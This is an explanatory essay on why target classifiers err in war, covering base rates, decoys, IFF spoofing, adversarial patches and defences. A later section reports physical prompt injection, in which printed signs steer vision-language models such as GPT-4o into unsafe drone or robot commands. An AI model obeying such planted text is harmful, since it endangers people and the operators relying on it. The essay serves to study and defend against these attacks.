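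Suppose a mistaken shootdown does 1 unit of harm, a missed missile 10 and a delay 0.2, and let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile. Firing is better than waiting if 1 − *p* is below 0.2, which means *p* is above 80%. Ignoring the object is better than waiting if 10*p* is below 0.2, which means *p* is below 2%. Between those thresholds, it is best to wait for more evidence, and the imaginary classifier's alarm, at 18%, falls in this range. As a real missile gets closer, delay does more harm and the range narrows. Once the harm from delay exceeds about 0.9, the range disappears and the crew has to choose between firing and ignoring the object.

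Even when there is time to abstain, a classifier may have to leave many cases undecided to keep its error rate low. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites a 2017 experiment in which an image classifier had to decline 40% of the images to reach an error rate of 2% on a standard test. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses.

It also works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that the usual ways of recalibrating scores barely help, because they rescale the scores without changing their order. Prior correction has the same limitation. If a friendly jet scores higher than a real missile before the correction, it still will afterward, and no single threshold can classify both correctly without better evidence or a better model.

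*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. An input may be ambiguous, like a descending jet whose path resembles a missile's, or it may be new, like a type of drone absent from the training data. A low confidence score can reveal ambiguity but doesn't reliably detect novelty, because a network may be very confident about an object unlike anything it was trained on.

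### Do people ignore base rates?

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought that people do not follow Bayes' rule when they weigh evidence. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* quotes their line about man, "he is not Bayesian at all", as typical of the early research. One of their best-known problems closely resembles combat identification. A cab causes an accident at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab as blue. Most people put the chance that the witness is right at about 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 41%.

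Experts did no better. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Nearly half said that a person with a positive result had a 95% chance of having the disease. The correct answer is about 2%.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in the 1990s that much of the difficulty came from how researchers presented the numbers. They replaced percentages with natural frequencies, or plain counts of cases. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version of their breast-cancer problem. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. These counts make it fairly easy to see that only 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive, about 8%, have cancer.

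Natural frequencies help, but less than their reputation suggests. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which the format raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%. In their own experiment, many people who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers did better, with 20% of answers correct using percentages and 39% using natural frequencies. For a Patriot crew, the equivalent would be a briefing that about nine out of every 50 alarms are real, though somebody would first have to know that number.

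In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued more broadly that people in these experiments usually gave base rates some weight, though not enough, and that researchers had oversold the idea that people ignore them. Word problems also supply a single base rate that the reader must accept as correct. In real life, base rates are often unreliable, out of date or open to dispute, so it may be sensible to give them less weight.

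### When people search, they miss rare targets

People seem to learn about base rates better from experience than from word problems, but a dangerous side effect is that they miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. This low-prevalence effect also appears in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and it is hard to eliminate, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

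Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but they were no worse at telling targets from other things. Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests publication bias, and few studies used targets rarer than 1%. Lapses of attention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention.

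Under the firing rule, the threshold should be higher when targets are rare. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 1% should raise the required likelihood ratio from 1 to 99. The same adjustment by searchers is harmful because missing a tumour or bomb is far worse than taking a second look.

Patriot crews' errors were false alarms, although weeks of watching friendly aircraft would have led them to miss missiles if they had behaved like these searchers. One likely reason is that the computer did the searching, so the crews' own thresholds mattered less. A lack of feedback may be another. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted objects one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer,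 people put more borderline cases in it. Air-defence crews get little feedback, so they might similarly come to see ordinary aircraft as threats. This is speculation, because the experiments did not involve military crews or labels from a computer.

### Which base rate should the crews have used?

It would be unfair to blame the Patriot crews for ignoring odds of 4,556 to 1, because that figure is an average over the whole month, which nobody could calculate until the month was over. The crews had to estimate the odds for one battery in one particular hour. Choosing which past cases to compare with the present one is known as the reference-class problem, and Bayes' rule doesn't solve it.

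Brookings points out that the batteries deployed expecting heavy missile attacks. The crews near Karbala on 2 April also had a specific warning that missiles were coming that night. Suppose an attack brings five missiles within range of a battery that is also tracking 20 friendly jets. The prior odds of a missile are 1 to 4, and an alarm from the imaginary classifier is 99.6% likely to be correct. Even if only one such warning in 20 is followed by an attack, precision over all the nights with warnings is 93%, so on these figures it was reasonable to believe the alarm.

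A warning can also affect how people interpret the evidence. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes a common model in which the observer gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor". Expecting many targets moves the starting point closer to "target", so the observer needs less evidence to choose it. This shift is justified if the expectation is correct. But observers may count the same expectation twice, as the Vincennes crew did, if it also changes what they perceive.

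The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a weaker case. Iraq did fire ballistic missiles in 2003, but the crew believed it was facing an anti-radiation missile, and Boese reports that Central Command's list of the weapons Iraq launched includes none. The crew couldn't have known on the fourth day of the war what that list would include. If anyone neglected a base rate, it was probably the people who had earlier set the computer's broad criteria and planned the approach to the airfield.

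In the F/A-18 case, the false-alarm rate may have been the more serious gap in the crews' knowledge. In the earlier example of nights with warnings, where one warning in 20 comes true, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 5% cuts precision from 93% to 20%. The Army could have measured that rate by counting false tracks like the ones Riggs saw in Kuwait before the invasion. Iraq was not yet firing missiles, so every missile on the screen was a false alarm.

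## How does deliberate deception change a classifier's errors?

Counting false alarms in peacetime, as the US Army could have done in Kuwait, gives a useful error rate only if nobody is trying to change it. An opponent trying to fool a classifier can influence which objects appear and how they look, so an error rate measured earlier may be a poor guide to the current one.

An opponent can deceive a classifier in three main ways. Hiding a real target causes misses. Presenting a false target, such as a wooden tank, causes false alarms, because the dummy is harmless even though it belongs to the enemy. Imitating a friend or a civilian causes misses and also gives defenders a reason to distrust real friends and civilians.

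### Hiding and decoys in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop violence against Kosovo's Albanian population. The Yugoslav troops in Kosovo faced no NATO ground force, so they could scatter and hide their vehicles under trees and in villages. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research institute RAND, notes that pilots had to positively identify targets but usually flew at medium altitude to avoid air defences. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72% of the time.

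The troops also set out decoys, and a NATO pilot recalled that these multiplied as the war went on (NDU Press, 2019). The number of vehicles NATO hit is still disputed.

| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian claim | 13 | 6 | 27 |

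The Pentagon's figures were a tentative estimate from the end of the bombing. NATO's came from a team that checked almost 2,000 pilot reports and accepted a strike only if a second source supported it. Newsweek used a draft by a survey team that had searched the ground for wrecks. Newsweek's count of 14 covers only tanks, whereas NATO's 93 includes self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks from the air. By NATO's definition there were 26 wrecks, according to a minister's answer to the British Parliament (Hansard, 2000).

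Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), a rebuttal from an association that supports the US Air Force, argued that wrecks were a poor measure of the damage. The survey team reached the sites four weeks to three months after the strikes, so the Yugoslavs had time to remove anything they could repair.

*Disjointed War* casts doubt on this explanation. The survey team found no drag marks, the Yugoslavs had few vehicles that could haul a tank, and the units leaving Kosovo displayed plenty of undamaged equipment. Yugoslavia also declared 1,016 tanks under an arms-control agreement in 2000, only nine fewer than the year before, though the declaration may have been false. John Barry, one of the Newsweek reporters, replied to the rebuttal in Air & Space Forces Magazine, noting that only 40 of the 956 munitions used in the strikes on tanks were precision-guided. He also quoted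 the survey team's view that pilots had probably misidentified many vehicles, including civilian ones.

Decoys account for only a small part of the known errors. The Independent reported that NATO's team sorted the 181 claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns into five groups: 26 wrecks, 67 strikes supported by other sources, 19 duplicates, 60 unconfirmed hits and 9 decoys. So at least 5% of the claimed hits were on decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed hits were also on decoys, the share would be 38%, but many of those bombs probably missed or did only minor damage. Across all vehicle types, the team identified only 25 strikes on decoys.

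Some of the 67 supported strikes may also have hit decoys. NATO counted a strike as successful if the bombs fell on what appeared to be a valid target. The two sources could be the pilot's report and the cockpit video, and a good decoy would look like a valid target in both.

The evidence that hiding worked is stronger. *Disjointed War* concludes that American air forces could do little damage to troops who scattered and used cover in rugged terrain.

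### Decoys in Ukraine

Russia has used decoys on a much larger scale. Since 2024 it has mixed unarmed foam or wood drones, whose radar echoes are close to that of the armed Shahed drone, into its attacks on Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites reports that decoys make up about 40 to 50% of the drones launched. Maurin served at a command post in Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and has since founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in their reputation.

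Suppose that 100 drones arrive, 50 armed and 50 decoys, and the defenders have 60 interceptors that never miss. If the defenders can tell the drones apart, they will destroy all the armed ones and have ten interceptors left. If they can't, they will use about 30 interceptors on false alarms, leaving only 30 for the armed drones, and about 20 armed drones will get through.

The decoys are also cheap, at less than $10,000 each according to Maurin, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. But neither the prices nor the share of decoys shows how many armed drones the decoys helped get through.

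Russian forces have also set up mannequins along roads to look like mobile air-defence teams, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). Miller (2026), reporting on the same mannequins in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, raised the possibility that AI could mistake a dummy for a soldier. That is plausible, but the evidence from Ukraine is mostly about people and conventional radar. Maurin says the effect of decoys on automated classifiers is his own proposal and that he has not observed it.

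### Imitating friends and civilians

During the Second World War, German aircraft carried an IFF transponder called Erstling so that German radar stations could recognise them. The Royal Air Force built a device, Perfectos, that triggered the transponder just as a German radar would. The reply revealed the aircraft's direction and distance, so British fighters could track German night fighters without a radar of their own.

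The Germans became suspicious when their night-fighter losses rose rapidly in late 1944. They told pilots to leave the transponder off until they approached a friendly airbase, where anti-aircraft gunners relied on its reply to know which planes not to shoot. Tired crews often forgot to switch it back on. Friendly-fire incidents increased, and the gunners became increasingly unable to act.

When combatants imitate civilians, they can put real civilians at risk. In Kosovo, according to the pilot's account from NDU Press, Serbian troops drove from village to village in civilian vehicles to carry out ethnic cleansing. NATO's rules prohibited air strikes on such vehicles. Relaxing the rule would have put people in real civilian vehicles at greater risk.

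### Why test accuracy says little about an opponent

An ordinary test measures a classifier's average error over a fixed set of cases, while an opponent looks for cases the classifier gets wrong. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier gets case *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of the test that consists of case *x*, and let *S* be the set of cases the opponent can bring about.

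| | Average (expected) error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Sum of *P*(*x*) × *e*(*x*) over all test cases | Largest *e*(*x*) for any *x* in *S* |
| Who chooses the cases | The tester | The opponent |

The worst-case formula does not include *P*(*x*), so it doesn't matter how rare a failure is in the test. A classifier that fails on one test image in 10,000 has an average error of 0.01%, but an opponent who can recreate that image at will can make the classifier fail every time.

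In practice the error rate usually falls between the average and the worst case, because no opponent can use its best trick every time. If the average error is 1% and in 5% of encounters the opponent uses a trick that always works, the overall error rises to about 6%, though a test without the trick would still measure 1%.

A test may not include any of the scenes that make a network fail. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, studied this using a program that draws simple scenes from a few dozen settings, such as lighting, layout and pose, and records the right answer for each scene. They trained neural networks on about five million random scenes, then searched for the settings that produced the largest errors. A network that estimates the positions of a person's joints was off by 16 millimetres on a typical scene and by 742 millimetres on the worst one they found.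 A network that estimates the angle of a surface was off by 0.89 degrees on a typical scene and by 43.4 degrees on the worst.

Random sampling rarely turns up such scenes. Nugent and Deng also trained networks on difficult scenes that a search picked out during training. On the surface task, random training would have needed to run 176 times as long to cover the most heavily searched thousandth of the settings equally well. The targeted training cut the worst joint error to 389 millimetres but raised the typical error from 16 to 27 millimetres. The true worst error without this training may be higher than 742 millimetres, because there was no way to tell whether the search had found the worst case. The scenes were also artificial, and an enemy in the field can't try millions of variations.

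Tests that include an attack can still miss a classifier's weakest points. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, examined classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause errors. A standard attack fooled one of them on 37% of the images it had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller also gave wrong labels to the 1% of training images that seemed easiest to push into another class. Once the classifier had learned those labels, small alterations reversed 91% of them. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness, because a false label may be easier to reverse than a true one. But the classifiers' scores on the standard robustness test barely changed, so that test did little to reveal the weakness.

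*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise between average and worst-case error that tolerates failure on a small proportion of the possible alterations to an input. This suits dust, rain and other disturbances that occur by chance, but it works less well against a determined enemy, who will look for the alterations that cause those failures.

### Why a second sensor helps less than expected

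If two sensors each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once only 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). Combining sensors can also locate an object more precisely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of pairing a radar, which measures distance well, with a camera, which measures direction well.

A decoy with the right shape for a camera and the right echo for a radar makes both sensors wrong at once. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the enemy presents such a decoy. If the sensors otherwise each err independently 1% of the time, both will be wrong with probability *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.0001.

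| Share of cases with a decoy that fools both | Both sensors wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 10.01% |

If one case in a thousand involved a decoy that fools both sensors, both would be wrong together 11 times as often. If one case in a hundred did, a single sensor would be wrong about 2% of the time and the pair about 1%, so the second sensor would halve the error rate instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

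An opponent can also exploit the rule for combining the sensors. If a system labels an object hostile only when both sensors report it as hostile, a decoy has to fool both, but a real target can escape by hiding from one. If one sensor's report is enough, hiding becomes harder but fooling the system with a decoy becomes easier.

Researchers on self-driving cars have found related weaknesses, mostly without considering an adversary. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software that combines sensor data often assumes the sensors' faults are independent. That assumption works fairly well when sunlight blinds a camera but not a radar. It can fail when a software fault corrupts or delays the data before the system combines them.

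*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five systems with eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images and three to the radar data. It found that combining sensors "does not inherently provide robustness". Moderate disturbances to the camera images severely reduced performance, even though the systems also had radar.

According to *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025), many systems that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser, blend the two kinds of data partway through processing, so bad data from one sensor contaminate the whole result. The paper proposes processing each sensor's data separately as well as together, so that the system can fall back on the healthy sensor. This should help when one sensor fails, but not when a decoy fools both, because neither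 sensor is then reliable.

A second sensor still helps against deception, because a dummy that has to look right and give the right radar echo is harder to build than one that only has to look right. But the benefit depends on how much harder it is to build, and multiplying the sensors' error rates doesn't measure that.

### When a friendly reply stops being proof

Suppose friends reply correctly to an IFF question 95% of the time and enemies 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.001, so a correct reply favours "friend" by 950 to 1. If enemies learn to imitate the reply successfully 10% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.1, or 9.5 to 1.

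With 1,000 friends and 1,000 enemies in the air, 950 friends and one enemy would have replied correctly before the deception. With it, the number of enemies who reply correctly rises to 100. Defenders who keep trusting the reply will let those 100 through, while ignoring it to stop them would remove the protection it gives 950 friends.

The choice is easier when enemies are rare. With only ten enemies among 1,000 friends, one enemy would get through by sending a false reply, and most commanders would probably keep trusting the signal. Commanders are most tempted to discount it during a heavy attack.

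Silence is still almost as strong a sign of an enemy. Friends fail to reply 5% of the time, and the share of enemies who fail to reply falls only from 99.9% to 90%, so the likelihood ratio of silence drops from 20 to 18. A friend with a broken transponder is therefore in nearly as much danger as before. If friends also start switching off their transponders, as the German crews did, silence loses most of its value as evidence too.

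Defenders who believe the enemy can imitate a friendly identification signal may discount it even if the enemy can't, which puts their own side at risk without any benefit. This is a good argument for encrypted IFF, despite the problem of out-of-date keys.

### Is deception too costly, or too easy to detect?

Deception takes effort and people often see through it, so it is easy to exaggerate what it can achieve. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reported that Ukrainian drone operators had found a dummy launcher in plain view near better-hidden real equipment. Maurin accepts that a decoy may work only while it is new, since a classifier trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognise it.

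Hiding can also keep an army from fighting. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the Kosovo war, argued that the air strikes had kept Yugoslavia's heavy weapons hidden and "ineffective". But according to *Disjointed War*, Yugoslav forces still controlled Kosovo and continued to attack civilians.

The record probably makes decoys look easier to detect than they are. A decoy that someone recognises may appear in a news report or damage survey, but a strike on a decoy that nobody recognises is recorded as a success.

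Defenders also have to be nearly certain that a drone is a decoy before they can safely hold their fire. Suppose they judge an approaching drone 90% likely to be a decoy, and their interceptors never miss. If an interceptor costs $500,000, firing is worthwhile when an armed drone would do more than $5 million of damage. If it costs $2,500, Maurin's price for one Ukrainian interceptor drone, the threshold falls to $25,000. A sufficient supply of cheap interceptors therefore weakens the effect of decoys, even if defenders get no better at recognising them.

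Such an advantage may not last. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones shot down Russian drones at a high rate in May 2026. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine shot down fell. Russia had changed the weapon rather than disguised it, but the result for Ukraine's defences was similar.

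## How easily are neural-network classifiers fooled in the physical world?

A wooden tank can fool both a pilot and a computer. Neural networks, the trained models behind most modern image recognition, also make mistakes that no person looking at the same scene would make, and an opponent can deliberately search for them. Researchers have known this since 2013 but still disagree about how much it matters outside the laboratory.

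### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a fixed limit, to make a model as wrong as possible. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss, *L*, is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The attacker leaves the model alone and searches for the change *δ* that

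maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) while keeping ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the limit. A typical limit lets each pixel change by about 3% of the range from black to white, which most people would not notice.

Such small changes work partly because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and calls the image a tank if the total is above zero. Random noise of 0.01 per pixel shifts the total by only about 0.004, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can raise or lower each pixel by 0.01 so that every change moves the total in the same direction, shifting it by 1.5. Real networks are more complicated, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave enough like sums for the same thing to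 happen.

Networks also rely on faint patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to people, according to a 2019 theory by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. An attacker can alter those patterns without changing anything a person would notice. A newer theory attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this is at least one cause and perhaps the main one, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network without it could still be vulnerable.

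### From image files to printed objects

A digital attack edits the image data directly. In war, the enemy would have to break into the system that carries the images, and an intruder with that access has simpler options, such as deleting them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that, given such access, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones.

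A physical attack alters the object or its surroundings and leaves the camera to record the change. The usual tool is a patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene. Within that area the attacker can change the pixels as much as the printer allows. But the patch has to work from different angles and distances, in different light and through an unfamiliar camera, so the attacker designs it to maximise the average loss over many simulated views:

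average over *t* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *p*)), *y*)

Here *p* is the patch, and each *t* places it in the scene under one random combination of conditions.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to image files could make neural networks misclassify them. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a single printed pattern that could fool a classifier in many scenes. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues attacked road-sign recognition with stickers. According to figures collected in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), their attack succeeded 63.5% of the time against the network they had designed it for but only 18.9% of the time against a different one. The lower figure is for a transfer attack, which the attacker develops on a substitute model and then tries on the real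 target. An enemy without a copy of the target's network would have to rely on this kind of attack.

Printing weakens many attacks. In one experiment in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), pasting patches into images digitally cut the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed copies cut it only to 0.90. The printer had altered the colour of 99% of the pixels, and the lighting varied even in controlled conditions.

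"Real-world" can also describe very easy tests. For *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), researchers stuck patterns on 1:12 scale model cars and photographed them from 5 and 10 centimetres away, equivalent to 60 centimetres and 1.2 metres from a real car. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a patch for hiding pedestrians that worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a more realistic test, in which a camera on a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a person with a printed sheet on their chest. The detector missed the person, but detected them with more than 90% confidence when they held a blank sheet, so the printed pattern caused the miss.

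### Hiding vehicles from above

The view from a drone or aircraft is closer to the military problem. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patches for three real cars and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used model that was then three years old. Its average confidence that a car was present fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch.

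That range matters because a system reports an object only when its confidence exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a car that starts at 0.95 and loses 25% still scores 0.71 and is reported, while one that loses 80% scores 0.19 and is missed. Both extremes came from the same white car, on which a roof patch cut confidence by 80% in shade on a side street but by only about 25% in sunlight in a car park.

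The simulation results also failed to predict which design would work better on a real car. On the side street, strips laid around the car cut confidence by 81% in simulation, compared with 71% for a patch on the roof. With the real white car in sunlight, the strips cut confidence by 25% and the roof patch by 71%. A roof patch moves with the car, but strips on the ground have to stay in the right place relative to it.

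*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeated the digital part of this work, including its comparisons with random patterns and simulated weather. It scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the cars and reports fewer false ones.

| What the detector saw | mAP, original images | mAP, with simulated weather |
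|---|---|---|
| Cars without patches | 56 | 34 |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20 | 16 |
| Optimised pattern on the roof | 6 | 7 |

Covering much of the roof with a random pattern accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost with roof patches. This suggests that the optimised patterns were not the main cause of the damage in that case, although Woo and Lee mainly credit them. An army that only wants to hide trucks might get most of the effect from a cheap random covering, but this test took place entirely on a computer, and a random pattern could perform differently outdoors.

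Radar image classifiers have the same weakness in principle. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated placing metal reflectors near a target to confuse networks that identify objects in synthetic aperture radar images, which combine echoes collected along a flight path. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the network, the attack fooled one model 69.1% of the time over a continuous range of viewing angles. The attack was not tested with real reflectors, which might have to be placed on uneven ground.

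### Signs that a model can read

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, have a different weakness because they can read text in images. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading printed text where a drone's or robot's camera would see it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. The attackers could query the model in advance and knew its general instructions, but did not know its internal workings.

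The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attackers wanted. The attackers did not use the images in the first three rows to design the signs. In the last two rows, a small robot car had to stop for an obstacle, and the attackers wanted the model to output a command to drive forward.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
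| Choosing a safe roof to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Real robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real robot car, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

Unlike the aerial patches, these signs worked about as well in the real world as in the tests on stored images. Text is designed to stay readable from different angles and in different light. GPT-4o was also easier to mislead than the weaker model, probably because it reads better, as Burbano and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models that read better could be more vulnerable unless they are also trained to distrust signs.

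In the police-car test, the drone's software mistook a civilian sports car for a police car because someone had added the police department's name to the image. A car painted that way might fool a person too. The robot car's mistake was stranger, as GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then directed the car forward because the sign implied that it was safe.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, dropped the assumption that the attacker can guess the user's instructions. They chose the text in advance without querying the target system and tested it on ten models. The attack succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulated buildings and cities, and more than 80% of the time on a real ground robot, despite changes in distance and lighting, rotated text and motion blur. These robots were not military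 systems. Bystanders can also notice a written command much more easily than a subtle pattern, but Burbano and colleagues found that Chinese and Spanish text also worked, which some bystanders would not understand.

### Four commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* described what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, which used altered speed-limit signs. To check how far such results carry over, Wang and colleagues took three published attacks that hide road signs and tried them on four recent cars from leading brands, at no more than 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons.

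Of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, both stop-sign attacks on the same car, worked in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. Poor copying probably does not explain the failures, since the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better against the networks they were designed for.

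The researchers suggest that the cars' memory may explain some of the failed attacks. Once three of the four cars had detected a sign, they remembered it until they passed its location, even if it vanished for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. But the two successful attacks were against a car with this memory, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. Something else must have protected that car, perhaps a network unlike the ones the attackers had practised on.

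One of the two attacks that always worked had a published transfer rate of under 20%. The average rate was therefore a poor guide to any particular car's vulnerability. An army could know that most attacks fail and still own the one vehicle on which they always succeed.

### What do the defences guarantee?

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. During training, the developer alters each example to mislead the network and teaches the network to classify the altered version correctly. Formally, the developer chooses the network's weights to minimise the average, across examples, of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. *PBCAT* (2025) adapts the method to physical attacks on object detectors, such as patterned clothing that hides its wearer from the detector.

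Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because the attack used in training finds only some of the worst changes, and the network may remain vulnerable to kinds of change that the developer never tried. It also tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), it makes a network stop using the fragile features that attackers exploit, many of which also help it classify normal images. Similarly, Nugent and Deng's training on difficult scenes reduced the worst error but raised the typical one.

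Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that they resist a defined set of attacks. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) cites PatchGuard and PatchCleanser as certified defences against adversarial patches. PatchGuard uses a network that computes each feature from a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The drawback is that no feature covers the object's whole shape.

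PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with masks, which the designer chooses so that any patch up to a certain size will lie entirely under at least one of them, wherever it is. Suppose the network would classify the clean image correctly with any two masks in place. Then, under a mask that hides the patch, its answer is correct and stays correct whichever second mask is added. A wrong answer under any other mask changes when the mask that hides the patch is added. The system can therefore find the right answer without knowing where the patch is, by looking for the answer that no second mask changes.

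The proof fails for any image that the network would get wrong with two pieces missing, which is likely for a small or half-hidden vehicle. It also does not cover a patch larger than the designer allowed for, or a truck painted all over. Allowing for larger patches requires larger masks, which hide more of the object and cause more mistakes on ordinary images. Checking the guarantee is also slow. With 36 masks, trying every mask and every pair takes 666 classifications per image.

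Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to detect the patch and erase it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared such defences and found that two effectively removed a printed patch. A third, which had done well on digital images, sometimes misclassified people as patches and erased them. In a military system, that error could hide a civilian from the software meant to protect them.

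Systems can also compare evidence over time. If an attack hides an object in 90% of looks and the looks are independent, it will succeed in all of ten looks only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A memory like the cars' therefore makes objects harder to hide, but it also makes them easier to fake, because a false object has to appear only once. An attack that works in just 10% of looks will succeed at least once in ten looks 65% of the time. A tracking system that never revises a hostile label would have the same flaw. Requiring several detections in a row reverses the trade-off, making false objects harder to create and real ones easier to hide. Neither method guarantees protection, since a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

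Agreement between different sensors has similar limits, because a good decoy can fool two at once. Requiring it still makes an attack harder, since there is no particular reason to expect a printed pattern that confuses a camera to affect a radar or a thermal sight.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Testing a new defence with old attacks is easy but often misleading. An old patch exploits the errors of the undefended network. If the defence merely replaces those errors with different ones, the old patch will fail and the defence will look successful, but an attacker who designs a new patch against the defended network can find the new errors. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner argued in a paper that MagNet, then a recent defence, was not robust to adversarial examples.

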